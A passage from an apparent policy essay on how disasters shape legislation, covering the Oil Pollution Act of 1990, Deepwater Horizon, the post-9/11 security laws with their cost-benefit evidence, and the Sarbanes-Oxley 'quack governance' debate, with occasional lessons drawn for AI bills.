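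The dispute over preemption continued for months after the spill. On 21 June Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 to keep preempting state liability laws. On 8 November the full House reversed that decision, voting 279 to 143 to let states keep stricter rules, and voted 213 to 207 to remove all liability limits in cases of negligence. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* attributed the industry's loss of influence to the damage in Alaska and the Bush administration's new interest in the environment. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted a veto if the bill was not changed. The House passed the bill on 9 November by 375 to 5.

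These votes fit Birkland's account of how a disaster weakens a settled group's hold on an issue. Oil and shipping interests had been able to rely on the House for years, but they lost on the floor what they had just won in a specialist committee. Still, the spill may not have changed many members' minds. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, looked at votes after the *Exxon Valdez*, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Love Canal and the Bhopal chemical leak. Representatives were on average less likely to support bills tied to these disasters. Yet Congress held significantly more hearings after them, according to a summary of the research, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007). Perhaps the bills that reach a vote after a disaster are more demanding than usual. The lopsided final vote on the oil bill is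 also poor evidence that members changed their minds, since many of the 375 who supported it had tried to weaken it the day before.

House and Senate negotiators then made little progress for months. One of their disagreements was over double hulls for tankers, which the House bill required and the Senate bill proposed only to study. In June 1990 the tanker *Mega Borg* caught fire off Galveston and released 5.1 million gallons of oil. In a trade-press column, *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, Crow (1990) thought this and an accident near New York might prompt Congress to act. The negotiators reached agreement on 26 July. The House approved the result by 360 to 0 and the Senate by 99 to 0, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August, almost 17 months after the spill in Alaska.

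### What the spill added

Much of the Act came from the old bills. The table compares the drafts that Jones described with the Act's main terms, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees Agree on Oil Spill Liability Measure for U.S.* (1990) reported them.

| Subject | Bills before the spill | The 1990 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker owners' limit | $60 million (House, 1987); no limit (Senate, 1986) | $1,200 per gross ton, with a minimum of $10 million for larger ships |
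| Offshore wells' limit | $75 million (House, 1981 and 1987) | $75 million, plus all cleanup costs |
| Industry-financed fund | $200 million (House, 1976); up to $500 million per spill (Senate, 1986) | $1 billion, with up to half for one spill |
| State liability laws | House would preempt them; Senate would not (1986) | No preemption |
| International conventions | House would join (1987) | United States stays out |
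| Double hulls | No requirement | Mandatory, with a phase-in |
| Company response plans | No requirement | Mandatory |

For a 50,000-ton tanker, the liability limit rose from $7.5 million under the old law to $60 million. The limit does not apply if the spiller was grossly negligent, committed wilful misconduct or broke a federal safety rule. The House had voted to remove it for ordinary negligence too, but the negotiators dropped that provision. The owner of the oil does not share the shipowner's liability. Victims can claim from the fund if their losses exceed the spiller's limit, the spiller is unknown, or a settlement takes too long.

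The old bills dealt mainly with paying for spills. After the Alaska spill, House leaders combined liability with prevention and response. Companies that run tankers and oil facilities now had to prepare plans for a worst-case spill, and the federal government took charge of major cleanups. The oil companies planned a response organisation with crews and equipment at five regional centres. Unlike the nuclear utilities' INPO, which inspects plants to prevent accidents, this organisation would act only after a spill.

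A double hull has a second steel skin around the cargo tanks, with a space between the two skins, so a rock can pierce the outer one without releasing oil. Tankers ordered after June 1990 needed a double hull to trade with the United States. Older ships had to leave American waters on a schedule based on their size and age. The largest single-hull tankers had to leave at 28 years old in 1995 and at 23 from 2000. Nearly all the rest had until 2010, though ships that unloaded at sea or at an offshore port could continue until 2015.

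Jones got a law after fourteen years but lost the preemption of state liability rules, which had been central to the committee's first bill. People who draft AI bills before a disaster should expect something similar. A disaster can give a stalled bill enough votes to pass, but it can also strengthen opponents of the sponsor's version.

### How much of the fall in spills was due to the Act?

Tankers and barges spilled more than a million gallons in American waters 18 times between 1973 and 1990, an average of once a year. There were no spills that large from 1991 to 1995, according to *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. If such spills had kept occurring independently at the old rate, the chance of five years without one would have been below 1%, so luck is not a good explanation for the change.

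Double hulls do not explain these years well either. The first compulsory retirements came in 1995, and double-hull ships made up 10% of the world's tankers in 1994, up from 4% in 1990. The National Research Council credited a combination of causes. Owners had become more aware of what a spill could cost them, partly because of the Act's liability rules. Ports inspected ships more closely, and the companies that hired tankers became choosier. The council's committee did not have good enough data to separate these causes, and could not confirm the general impression that better ships were now calling at American ports.

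Spills had also been falling before 1989. According to *Watching Washington Views on Double Hulls* (Crow, 1990), an oil executive arguing against a double-hull mandate told Congress that the world had averaged 23 tanker spills of more than 5,000 barrels a year in the 1970s and eight in the 1980s. The decline was real, and it continued. ITOPF counted 358 spills of at least seven tonnes worldwide in the 1990s, 181 in the 2000s and 63 in the 2010s. The American law cannot account for all of that decline, but it did influence shipping elsewhere, because the United States asked the UN's shipping agency for an international double-hull rule in November 1990, and a similar rule took effect in 1993. The United States did not have to wait for a treaty, since tanker owners who wanted to carry oil for American importers had to follow American rules anyway, whereas Chernobyl's neighbours had no such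 leverage over Soviet reactors.

The evidence for double hulls is stronger from the period after enough of them had entered service. *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) examined individual accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008. It found that a double hull reduced the average spill size by 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in barge accidents. Because the study compared ships operating in the same period, general improvements in shipping are less likely to explain the result, though the newer ships may have differed in other ways. Double hulls were never certain to prevent another *Exxon Valdez*. The Coast Guard told Congress in August 1989 that a double hull would have reduced that spill by 25% to 60%, according to Living Oceans' *Limitations of Double-Hull Tankers*.

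Congress chose double hulls before a study it could have used was ready. The study compared 17 designs and found that none was best in every accident but that the double hull was among the best value, as Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* reported. The choice of double hulls therefore held up fairly well, but the detailed design rules did not. Regulators had kept using guidelines written for single hulls, and more than half of the smaller double-hull tankers in service by the late 1990s had cargo tanks that ran the full width of the ship. The National Research Council calculated that such a ship would lose about twice as much oil in an accident, on average, as a double-hull tanker with divided tanks. Some could also become unstable while loading. The council put the extra cost of a double-hull world fleet at about $30 billion over 20 years, or ten cents for each barrel carried.

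The Act very probably reduced spills, first by making them more expensive for shipowners and later by requiring double hulls. How much of the decline it caused is unknown.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The well released about 168 million gallons of oil before engineers contained it almost three months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills*. That is roughly 15 times the size of the *Exxon Valdez* spill, yet Congress passed no law comparable to the Oil Pollution Act in response.

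The obvious target for reform was the $75 million limit on damages from offshore wells. Jones's committee had first put that figure in a bill in 1981, and Congress used it unchanged in 1990. Bush had threatened to veto the Act without a cap, and smaller drilling companies had lobbied for one, according to people interviewed in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern, 2010). By 2010 the figure, which nobody had updated, was a tiny fraction of the damage. Any bill shelved for years carries this risk. BP said it would pay more than the cap, which made the law's failure less urgent for the people harmed.

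The House passed a bill in July 2010 that would have removed the cap. In the Senate, Republicans and some Democrats from oil states argued that unlimited liability would drive small companies out of business. Senators also disagreed about when to lift a temporary ban on deepwater drilling. The majority leader, Harry Reid, postponed a vote until September, and the Senate never held one.

Several of the explanations people gave Mulkern are only partly convincing. One was that the majority party had tighter margins than in 1990, but the Democrats held 255 House seats, compared with 260 in 1990, and two more Senate seats. Another was that the Gulf spill produced fewer striking pictures. This is partly right, because much of the oil stayed offshore, but television channels showed live video of the leaking well for weeks. Hoffbauer and Ramos (2014) found that much of the attention went to the economic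 and legal consequences, and less to environmental damage.

Timing and party politics are more persuasive explanations. In 1989 Congress had more than a year before the next election, and a Republican president wanted a reputation as an environmentalist. In 2010 the midterm elections were less than seven months away when the rig exploded, and Republican leaders saw little to gain from supporting an environmental bill. Jobs in the damaged states also mattered. A rule on tanker hulls did not threaten drilling in Alaska, but Louisiana had both spilled oil on its coast and workers who depended on offshore wells.

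The Act itself was probably another reason. It already let the government direct the cleanup and pursue BP for its costs, so Congress had less to fix. The Interior Department could also change the drilling rules without new legislation. Its Minerals Management Service had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and policed their safety, a conflict similar to the one the Kemeny Commission had criticised at the nuclear regulator. In May 2010 the interior secretary ordered the agency's break-up, and by October 2011 separate bureaus handled leasing, safety enforcement and revenue.

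New rules in October 2010 required companies to run formal safety programmes and strengthened checks on well design and on blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. Congress passed a narrower law in 2012, which sent most of the civil penalties from the Deepwater Horizon spill to the Gulf states but left the liability cap alone. The Interior Department raised the cap to about $134 million in 2014, but only to adjust for inflation. Agency rules are also easier to undo than a statute. The Obama administration tightened the requirements for controlling wells in 2016, the Trump administration relaxed them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023.

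## The September 11 attacks and the security laws that followed

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Congress, which had done far less in response to eight years of warnings, passed a sweeping surveillance law in just over six weeks and an aviation security law less than four weeks after that. It had taken almost 17 months to pass an oil law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

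### Warnings that produced little

In February 1993 terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center, killing six people and injuring more than a thousand. Ramzi Yousef, who planted it, later said he had hoped to kill 250,000. The FBI made its first arrest within a week, because the man who had rented the truck kept asking for his deposit back. The attack was a potential focusing event by Birkland's definition.

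*Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, argues that the successful prosecution of the 1993 World Trade Center bombers did some harm. Prosecutors have to prove the defendants' guilt, and a trial is poorly suited to examining whether worse attacks are coming. The convictions left an impression that the police and courts could cope with terrorism. People remembered the bomber who tried to get back his deposit on the rental van better than they remembered Yousef, who led the plot. An AI company that quickly traced and patched the fault behind an incident might leave the public with a similar impression.

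Security improved slightly. The State Department computerised its list of suspected terrorists, and by 1998 border officials had used the list to turn away 97 people. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, President Bill Clinton asked Congress for wider wiretap powers for the FBI, but Congress left most of them out of the antiterrorism law it passed the next year.

In July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island. Many people wrongly suspected a bomb, and President Clinton appointed the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, led by Vice President Al Gore. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) contained 57 recommendations, according to *Aviation Safety and Security* (1997), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency. The report concentrated on bombs and did not mention suicide hijackings. The mistaken theory about Flight 800 probably reinforced that emphasis,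 though aviation officials already considered bombs the greater danger.

The Gore Commission proposed that the FBI and CIA supply terrorist watchlists for checking passengers, which might have helped in 2001. Four years after the proposal, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 12 names on its no-fly list, while a State Department list held about 60,000. The FAA's longtime head of aviation security said he first heard of the longer list at a public hearing in 2004. Aviation Week's *Gore Commission Weighs In On User Funding, Backs Off On Baggage Matching* reported that the commission retreated from another proposal, to match every checked bag to a passenger on board. FlightGlobal later reported that almost all the recommendations had taken effect for international flights, but all four planes hijacked in 2001 were on domestic routes. An FAA security official described the airlines'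 approach to security rules as "decry, deny and delay".

The last major warning before the attacks came from a commission that the defense secretary had set up in 1998 under two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. The U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century predicted in its *Road Map for National Security* (2001), published that January, that an attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. It recommended creating a National Homeland Security Agency, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that FEMA, the federal disaster-relief agency, would form its core. A congressman turned the idea into a bill in March, and senators discussed the report at a hearing in April (U.S. Senate, *Homeland Defense*, 2001), but the bill stalled. The 9/11 Commission could not find any polling organisation that had asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight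 months of 2001.

### Three laws at three speeds

| Law | Signed | Days after the attacks | Main effect | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | 26 October 2001 | 45 | Wider surveillance powers; easier sharing of intelligence with prosecutors | Similar or narrower powers in earlier laws |
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 19 November 2001 | 69 | A new agency, the TSA, with federal airport screeners | Gore Commission proposals on screening |
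| Homeland Security Act | 25 November 2002 | 440 | A department formed from 22 agencies | The Hart-Rudman plan and a bill based on it |

The PATRIOT Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1. Much of it extended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, under which a special court approves surveillance of suspected spies and foreign terrorists inside the United States. The FBI could already use FISA to get records from hotels and transport companies, and section 215 extended this power to records of almost any kind. Criminal investigators could already get "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect who keeps changing phones. Section 206 gave intelligence investigators the same tool. Officials could draft the law quickly because they were mostly widening powers they already knew.

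The aviation law took longer because of a dispute over who should employ the screeners. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How Did Hijackers Get Past Airport Security?*, the Transportation Department's inspector general urged Congress in September to put a federal body in charge of all screening. The Senate agreed by 100 to 0, but the House voted to keep private contractors under federal supervision, so the two chambers had to compromise.

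The Hart-Rudman plan was the best-prepared proposal but the slowest to pass. Ten days after the attacks, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs reprinted it in the record of its hearing, *Responding to Homeland Threats* (2001). But President George W. Bush preferred a small White House office and did not ask for a department until June 2002. Senators then argued for months about its employees' job protections. The new department also took staff and money from several agencies, whereas giving the FBI new powers took nothing away from others. Drafting a plan in advance saves time, but it doesn't remove opposition to such transfers.

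### Did the laws fix what had gone wrong?

Congress passed all three laws before it had the results of a full investigation. It created the 9/11 Commission the same week Bush signed the Homeland Security Act, and the commission reported in July 2004. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, another chapter of the report, identifies failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The laws addressed some of these failures, mostly those in capabilities.

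The PATRIOT Act's rules on sharing information targeted a real problem that officials called "the wall". In 1995 the Justice Department set rules for how FBI intelligence agents passed material from FISA surveillance to criminal prosecutors. Agents wrongly came to believe that they could share almost nothing, even with FBI colleagues on the same squad. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that officials routinely ignored the intent of the rules. The new law removed a legal obstacle, but clear instructions could have removed much of it years earlier. Some failures had little to do with the law. In March 2000 the CIA received a report that Nawaf al Hazmi, a future hijacker, had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody grasped the report's importance, and the commission found no evidence that anyone told the FBI.

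Both the airport security rules and the screeners who applied them were weak. Screeners often missed even obvious test items, but even a perfect screener would have let through knives with blades under four inches, because the airlines' guide, written with the FAA's help, allowed them. A computer system selected more than half of the 19 hijackers for extra screening, but that screening covered only their checked luggage. Officials could have changed both rules without creating a new agency.

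Securing cockpits required a change in crews' behaviour as well as stronger doors. The FAA had taught crews to give in to hijackers and land, because hijackers usually wanted to negotiate. When people proposed reinforced doors in early 2001, a pilots' union official said that if hijackers threatened a flight attendant, "I'm going to open the door". On the morning of September 11, months before the aviation law passed, passengers on the fourth plane fought back after hearing by phone about the other three.

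The 9/11 Commission listed stronger doors, longer no-fly lists and air marshals on domestic flights among the fixes that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested before the attacks. The aviation law and the rules that followed it therefore covered several real gaps. But the commission objected that over 90% of the TSA's annual $5.3 billion went to aviation, "to fight the last war", while railways, ports and air cargo remained exposed and the agency had no overall plan based on risk.

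Congress reformed the intelligence agencies later. It created a director of national intelligence in December 2004, five months after the commission proposed one, so in this case the investigation reopened the policy window. Congress did less to reform its own oversight. John Lehman, a former commissioner, told The Washington Times (2011) that the government had carried out 32 of the commission's 41 recommendations to some degree, but that the problems with congressional oversight had got worse. When the commission reported, 88 committees and subcommittees oversaw the homeland security department, and by 2011 there were more.

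### Cockpit doors and air marshals

How much safety did the money buy? Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, tried to find out for measures against a repeat of September 11, in which hijackers take over a plane and crash it into a target. Nobody knows how often terrorists will try this, so the researchers worked backwards. A measure breaks even when

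*p* × *L* × *R* = *C*

where *p* is the yearly number of attacks that would otherwise succeed, *L* is the loss from one of them, *R* is the extra share of attacks that the measure stops and *C* is its yearly cost. They solved for *p* and left readers to judge whether attacks were that frequent.

To estimate *R*, they treated security as a series of independent layers. They assumed that each of 11 checks before boarding has a 10% chance of stopping a hijacker, so the chance of getting past all of them is 0.9^11, or 31%. For the layers on board, they assumed a 5% chance that passengers would stop the attack, 10% for the crew, 1% for a police officer who happened to be travelling, and 75% for the reinforced door. All the layers together stop about 93% of attacks, so any further measure can only reduce the remaining 7%.

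They set the loss at $50 billion, roughly midway between an attack like the one on the Pentagon and half the total cost of September 11. The results for three additional measures were:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Extra attacks stopped | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier, used while the cockpit door is open | $13.5 million | 5 in 100 | One every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 in 100 | About one every 50 years |
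| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 in 100 | More than two a year |

The government employed 33 air marshals before the attacks and at least 2,500 a decade later, but they were probably on fewer than 5% of flights. Even with the model's generous assumption of 10%, the best estimate of their effect was 0.6 in 100, which the researchers rounded up to 1. Without the rounding, the break-even point is about four attacks a year.

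The reinforced doors do much better. Airlines spent $300 million to $500 million on them over ten years. In the model, the doors raise the share of attacks stopped from about 73% to 93%, so they would pay for themselves if such an attack were attempted once every 200 to 330 years. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of US Aviation Security*, published by the same two researchers in 2008, put the cost of each life saved at $800,000 for the doors and $180 million for the marshals.

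These estimates depend on guesses about how well each layer works, and the layers are not really independent. The model covers only one kind of attack, while marshals can be moved at short notice to meet a new threat. Terrorists might try more often if they knew the marshals had gone. Stewart and Mueller include deterrence in a layer's effect but have no direct way to measure it. Mueller has said that a passenger's chance of dying in a terrorist attack on a given flight is one in 80 million, according to the Mershon Center's *Sky-high spending?*. That figure is for flights with the security in place, so it can't show that the security is unnecessary. Still, the gap in cost-effectiveness between the doors and the marshals is too wide for moderate errors to close.

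The doors create a risk that the model leaves out. Stewart and Mueller point out that a locked door protects an attacker already inside the cockpit. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

They proposed cutting the marshals by 75%, doubling the spending on armed pilots and adding the second barriers. With the other two changes in place, keeping the marshals at full strength would stop only one extra attack in a thousand, for $900 million a year. Congress did not order the FAA to require second barriers until 2018, and the FAA finished the rule, for new aircraft only, in 2023. Without a recent hijacking to create urgency, one of the cheapest measures took far longer to adopt than the expensive ones had in 2001.

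### Extra deaths on the road

Some of the harm came from how people reacted to the attacks. Americans flew 20% fewer passenger miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and some of the people who avoided flying seem to have driven instead. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) compared driving and fatal crashes before and after the attacks. Traffic on rural interstate highways was growing by about 1% a year before September, but in the last three months of 2001 it was 5.2% higher than in the same months of 2000.

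Fatal crashes exceeded their 1996–2000 average in each of the 12 months after the attacks and then returned to normal, as did the amount of driving. After subtracting the slight increase seen earlier in 2001, Gigerenzer counted 1,505 extra crashes. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers and crew killed on the four planes.

Gigerenzer called the number an estimate and acknowledged that such data cannot rule out every other explanation. An earlier version appeared in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, and critics objected that national totals cannot show whether the people who died had given up flying. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012), in *9/11, Act II*, partly answered this by comparing regions, and found that differences in how much driving increased best explained where deaths rose. The effect is not universal.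 Spaniards avoided trains after the Madrid bombings of 2004 but did not drive more. After the London bombings of 2005, Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, found 214 extra cycling casualties in six months but no detectable rise in car accidents.

Fear of flying probably caused most of the extra American road deaths after the attacks, so they shouldn't be attributed to the new laws. But visible security may have saved lives on the roads by persuading people to fly again, even if it stopped no terrorists. Longer airport queues would have had the opposite effect by encouraging people to drive, especially on short trips, where driving is a realistic alternative.

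### What happened to the sunset clauses

Sixteen of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005 under a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In 2004 Congress added a temporary "lone wolf" power to monitor a foreigner suspected of terrorism who had no known link to a foreign government or group. Congress was responding to the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student detained in August 2001. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* describes how FBI agents in Minneapolis disagreed with headquarters about whether they could get a warrant to search Moussaoui's computer.

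The 9/11 Commission thought the PATRIOT Act's information-sharing provisions were beneficial on balance, and noted that many of the others merely updated old laws for digital technology. But it wanted the government to prove that each power it kept actually improved security and had adequate supervision. *What the 9/11 Commission's Report Should Contain* (Rosenzweig and Carafano, 2004), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, had called for renewal of the Act's temporary provisions. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, took the commission's demand for proof to mean that the government had not justified the powers, and urged Congress to keep the temporary provisions' expiry dates.

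In March 2006, Congress settled most of the argument in the government's favour by making 14 of the 16 provisions permanent, including the main ones on information sharing. The dispute over the other two lasted longer.

| Power | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Business records (section 215) | Renewed several times, narrowed in 2015, lapsed in 2020 |
| Roving wiretaps (section 206) | Renewed several times, lapsed in 2020 |
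| Lone wolf (2004) | Renewed several times, apparently never used, lapsed in 2020 |

The expiry dates forced Congress to vote on renewing section 215, but the votes became a meaningful review only after a leak and a court ruling. In 2013 journalists revealed that the National Security Agency was secretly using the section to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Until then, Congress had renewed the power more than once without public debate about the programme. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow the bulk collection, as ZwillGen's *Three Provisions of PATRIOT Act Expired* (2015) noted. The powers were due to expire a few weeks later. Congress missed that deadline by a day, then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection and renewed all three powers.

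The second lapse began on 15 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic took over the agenda. That month the Senate passed a 77-day extension without debate, but the House left town without voting on it, according to the digital-rights group EFF. On 17 March Senator John Thune made the case for renewal in *FISA* (2020), a Senate speech. The government had called these powers critical for years, according to *Government FISA Authorities Sunset* (2020), but Congress did not restore them in the year that followed. This is weaker evidence that the powers were unnecessary than it seems, because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, they still applied to investigations already under way and to possible offences committed before the expiry date.

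The air marshal program had no such deadline. Congress approves its budget every year, but the 2001 aviation law did not require Congress to decide again whether to keep the program.

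## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the charge that crisis laws are badly designed

Congress wrote the September 11 laws quickly, and some of the measures they funded, such as the air marshals, were poor value. Some legal scholars think this is typical of laws passed in a crisis, and critics have made the same charge against AI bills. Their standard example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on how publicly traded American companies keep and check their accounts. The Act is a good test of the charge because accounting failures are common enough to count, and researchers had already studied some of its main ideas when Congress adopted them.

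### Enron, WorldCom and a vote of 99 to 0

Enron, a Houston energy-trading company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept out of its main accounts. It went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large fees from Enron for other work.

The House passed a fairly mild Republican bill in April 2002, 334 to 90, but interest then faded. In early June the Senate's majority leader hoped at best for a vote after the August recess. Later that month WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. The Senate brought forward a stricter bill by Paul Sarbanes, a Democrat, and debated it for a week. On 23 July the stock market was more than a third below its level of a year earlier. Two days later the Senate passed the final version 99 to 0, and the House passed it 423 to 3. President George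 W. Bush signed it on 30 July.

Enron alone might have produced a weaker law or none. The stalled bill began moving only after a second scandal, just as the *Mega Borg* fire had revived the oil negotiations.

The Act created a regulator for auditors and raised the criminal penalties for fraud. Section 404 required companies to write an annual report on their internal controls, the procedures that stop staff from recording false or mistaken figures, and to have an outside auditor check the report.

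### Romano's argument

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, reviewed the research on four other provisions. Federal law had mostly required companies to disclose information and left the states to regulate how companies were run, but these provisions regulated that directly.

| Provision | What the studies found |
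|---|---|
| Only independent directors may sit on the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit | 16 studies: 10 found no benefit from full independence, 5 found one and 1 was inconsistent |
| Auditors may not sell a list of other services to companies they audit | 25 studies: 15 found no link with audit quality, 1 found none at the biggest firms, 3 found an improvement and 6 found some harm |
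| Companies may not lend money to their executives | 1 study: loans slightly increased the executives' shareholdings, which was their usual purpose |
| The chief executive and finance chief must certify the accounts | 2 studies of an earlier rule, with conflicting results |

Romano concluded that the provisions would probably not help investors and that Congress should make them optional or return most of these matters to the states.

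Romano draws on Kingdon to explain why Congress adopted these provisions. As chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, Arthur Levitt had tried for years to stop auditors from selling other services to their clients. The accounting profession had bipartisan support in Congress, so in 2000 he had to settle for a partial ban. By 2002 the profession had lost its credibility, and the Democrats who controlled the Senate trusted Levitt's advice. In Kingdon's terms, Levitt was a policy entrepreneur with a finished proposal, which Congress could adopt whether or not it was a good remedy for what had happened at Enron.

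Congress put even less work into the ban on loans to company officers. A former SEC chairman had suggested that companies disclose such loans and let shareholders vote on the larger ones. Sarbanes included only a disclosure rule in the bill, because some witnesses had described good reasons for lending, such as helping an employee move house. On 9 July Bush called on companies to stop making loans to their officers. Three days later the Senate turned the disclosure rule into a ban, without debate.

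Few legislators looked closely at most of these provisions. Only 28 senators mentioned the rules on audit committees, loans or certification, and nearly all did so while listing the bill's contents. The Senate committee heard no witnesses from business groups. No witness who discussed audit committees mentioned the research on whether independent directors make a difference.

### How well the criticism holds up

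Spence and Prentice (2007) replied in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* that the research was more favorable to the Act than Romano had claimed, and that Congress had acted less rashly than critics assumed.

Romano's own list of studies gives some support to this reply. Four of the 16 studies of audit committees measured things like profits and share prices and found no effect, but the rule's purpose was to prevent false accounts. The other 12 dealt with fraud or the quality of accounts. Six of them found no benefit from full independence, five found a benefit, and one had inconsistent results. Romano rejected three of the five favourable studies for flawed methods, perhaps rightly. Even so, the studies are few and divided, and they don't show that the rule was useless.

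Most of the studies also compared companies that had chosen their own arrangements, which could bias the results. The studies would understate the benefit of independent directors if companies with a higher risk of fraud chose more of them as a precaution, and overstate it if well-run companies did. Many papers also relied on a rough sign of manipulation called "abnormal accruals", the gap between a company's accounting adjustments and what a statistical model predicts. Romano acknowledges that much of the research was not available to Congress in 2002.

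The case against the ban on other services is stronger. In 2000 a panel reviewed 126 audits in depth, including 37 in which the auditor also did work for the client other than tax advice. The panel found that this work made none of the 37 audits worse and made about a quarter of them more effective. The accounting profession's oversight board had set up the panel, though at Levitt's request. The SEC dismissed the finding, writing that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear".

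However, haste does not explain this ban very well. Twenty-one senators discussed it, as many as discussed the new regulator for auditors, and the SEC had argued with the profession about it for years. The loan ban is a much better example of a mistake made in a hurry. Romano's charge also covers only part of the Act, since the article does not assess whether the new regulator, the biggest change in the House bill, was a good idea.

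*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers. It found that the Act had survived almost intact, and that informed survey respondents thought it had improved financial reporting. The direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on smaller companies, but they came down over time as regulators changed how they applied the law. According to the summary of the review in The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), many of the disasters that critics predicted had not happened, but it was still hard to establish that the Act had done more good than harm. As with the nuclear reforms, the law's effects are hard to isolate, because the rules reached most companies at about the same time and stock exchanges and investors were changing their demands too.

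The burden on small companies was the clearest design fault. *The Sarbanes–Oxley Act* (John and Marano, 2007) blamed most of the compliance costs on Section 404, which is only 168 words long. In a survey that Romano cites, companies with revenues above $5 billion expected to spend an average of $2.9 million on outside help, software and extra audit fees to comply with the internal-control rules. Companies with revenues below $25 million expected to spend $222,200, about 15 times as much in proportion to their revenue. Only ten small companies answered, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but later research also found that the burden was heavier on small companies. In 2007 the auditors' regulator replaced its first standard for auditing internal controls with a less demanding one, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from these audits.

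Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, accepted that the Act was unevenly drafted and that Congress had not vetted it in the usual way, but thought it had improved how companies were run. Brown attributed much of the anger at the Act to ideology, since it rejected a popular academic view that competition between states steadily improves company law. Overall, the evidence supports a narrower charge than "quack" law. Congress made some expensive mistakes in the details, and at least one, the loan ban, probably would not have survived a proper debate.

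### Without a crisis, perhaps no law at all

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, agrees with Romano that securities laws tend to follow market crashes, but draws the opposite lesson in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Investors are a "latent group", meaning they share an interest but are too scattered to organise. Each would gain only a little from better rules, so few will pay for a campaign. Banks and accounting firms are few, rich and well organised, and they usually win. A crisis gives political entrepreneurs a reason to bear the cost of organising investors, and for a while they can beat the industry. Once attention fades, the industry gets back much of what it lost.

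On Coffee's account, waiting for a calmer time gives the industry's lobbyists time to regain control. The history of the oil bills fits this account well, since their sponsors failed to pass a liability law during fourteen years of ordinary politics.

Romano would say that Congress sensibly rejected a rule that lacked evidence when Levitt lost in 2000, while Coffee would say that a rich profession protected its income. Both may be true, since an organised industry blocks good and bad proposals alike, and a crisis can let both through. Coffee's argument explains why reformers need to make use of a crisis, but it doesn't show that the proposal they have ready is any good.

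Congress also writes bad laws in ordinary times, so settling the matter would require comparing laws passed in crises with laws passed in ordinary times, which Romano does not do. The article's other examples are also crisis laws, including a 1921 law on grain futures in which Congress blamed speculators for low prices caused by a grain surplus.

*Policy Shock* (2017), a book edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares how the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments made cosmetic changes that disguised inaction. Others changed incentives, required more disclosure, reorganised agencies or tightened standards. The result depends a good deal on how officials interpret the event and what institutions they already have, so a crisis does not push every government into the same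 kind of hasty law. The book's range of cases makes it hard to believe that crisis laws are all bad in the same way, though it cannot show that they are better than other laws.

### Fear, reputation and blame

Some critics of crisis laws point to psychology. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how this habit can spread through a society in an "availability cascade", where expressing a belief makes it more prominent and so seem more plausible, which leads more people to express it. Some people join because they assume that others know something, and some keep their doubts to themselves to avoid disapproval. Activists may set off a cascade to advance their agenda. Kuran and Sunstein think the result is sometimes useful and sometimes harmful.

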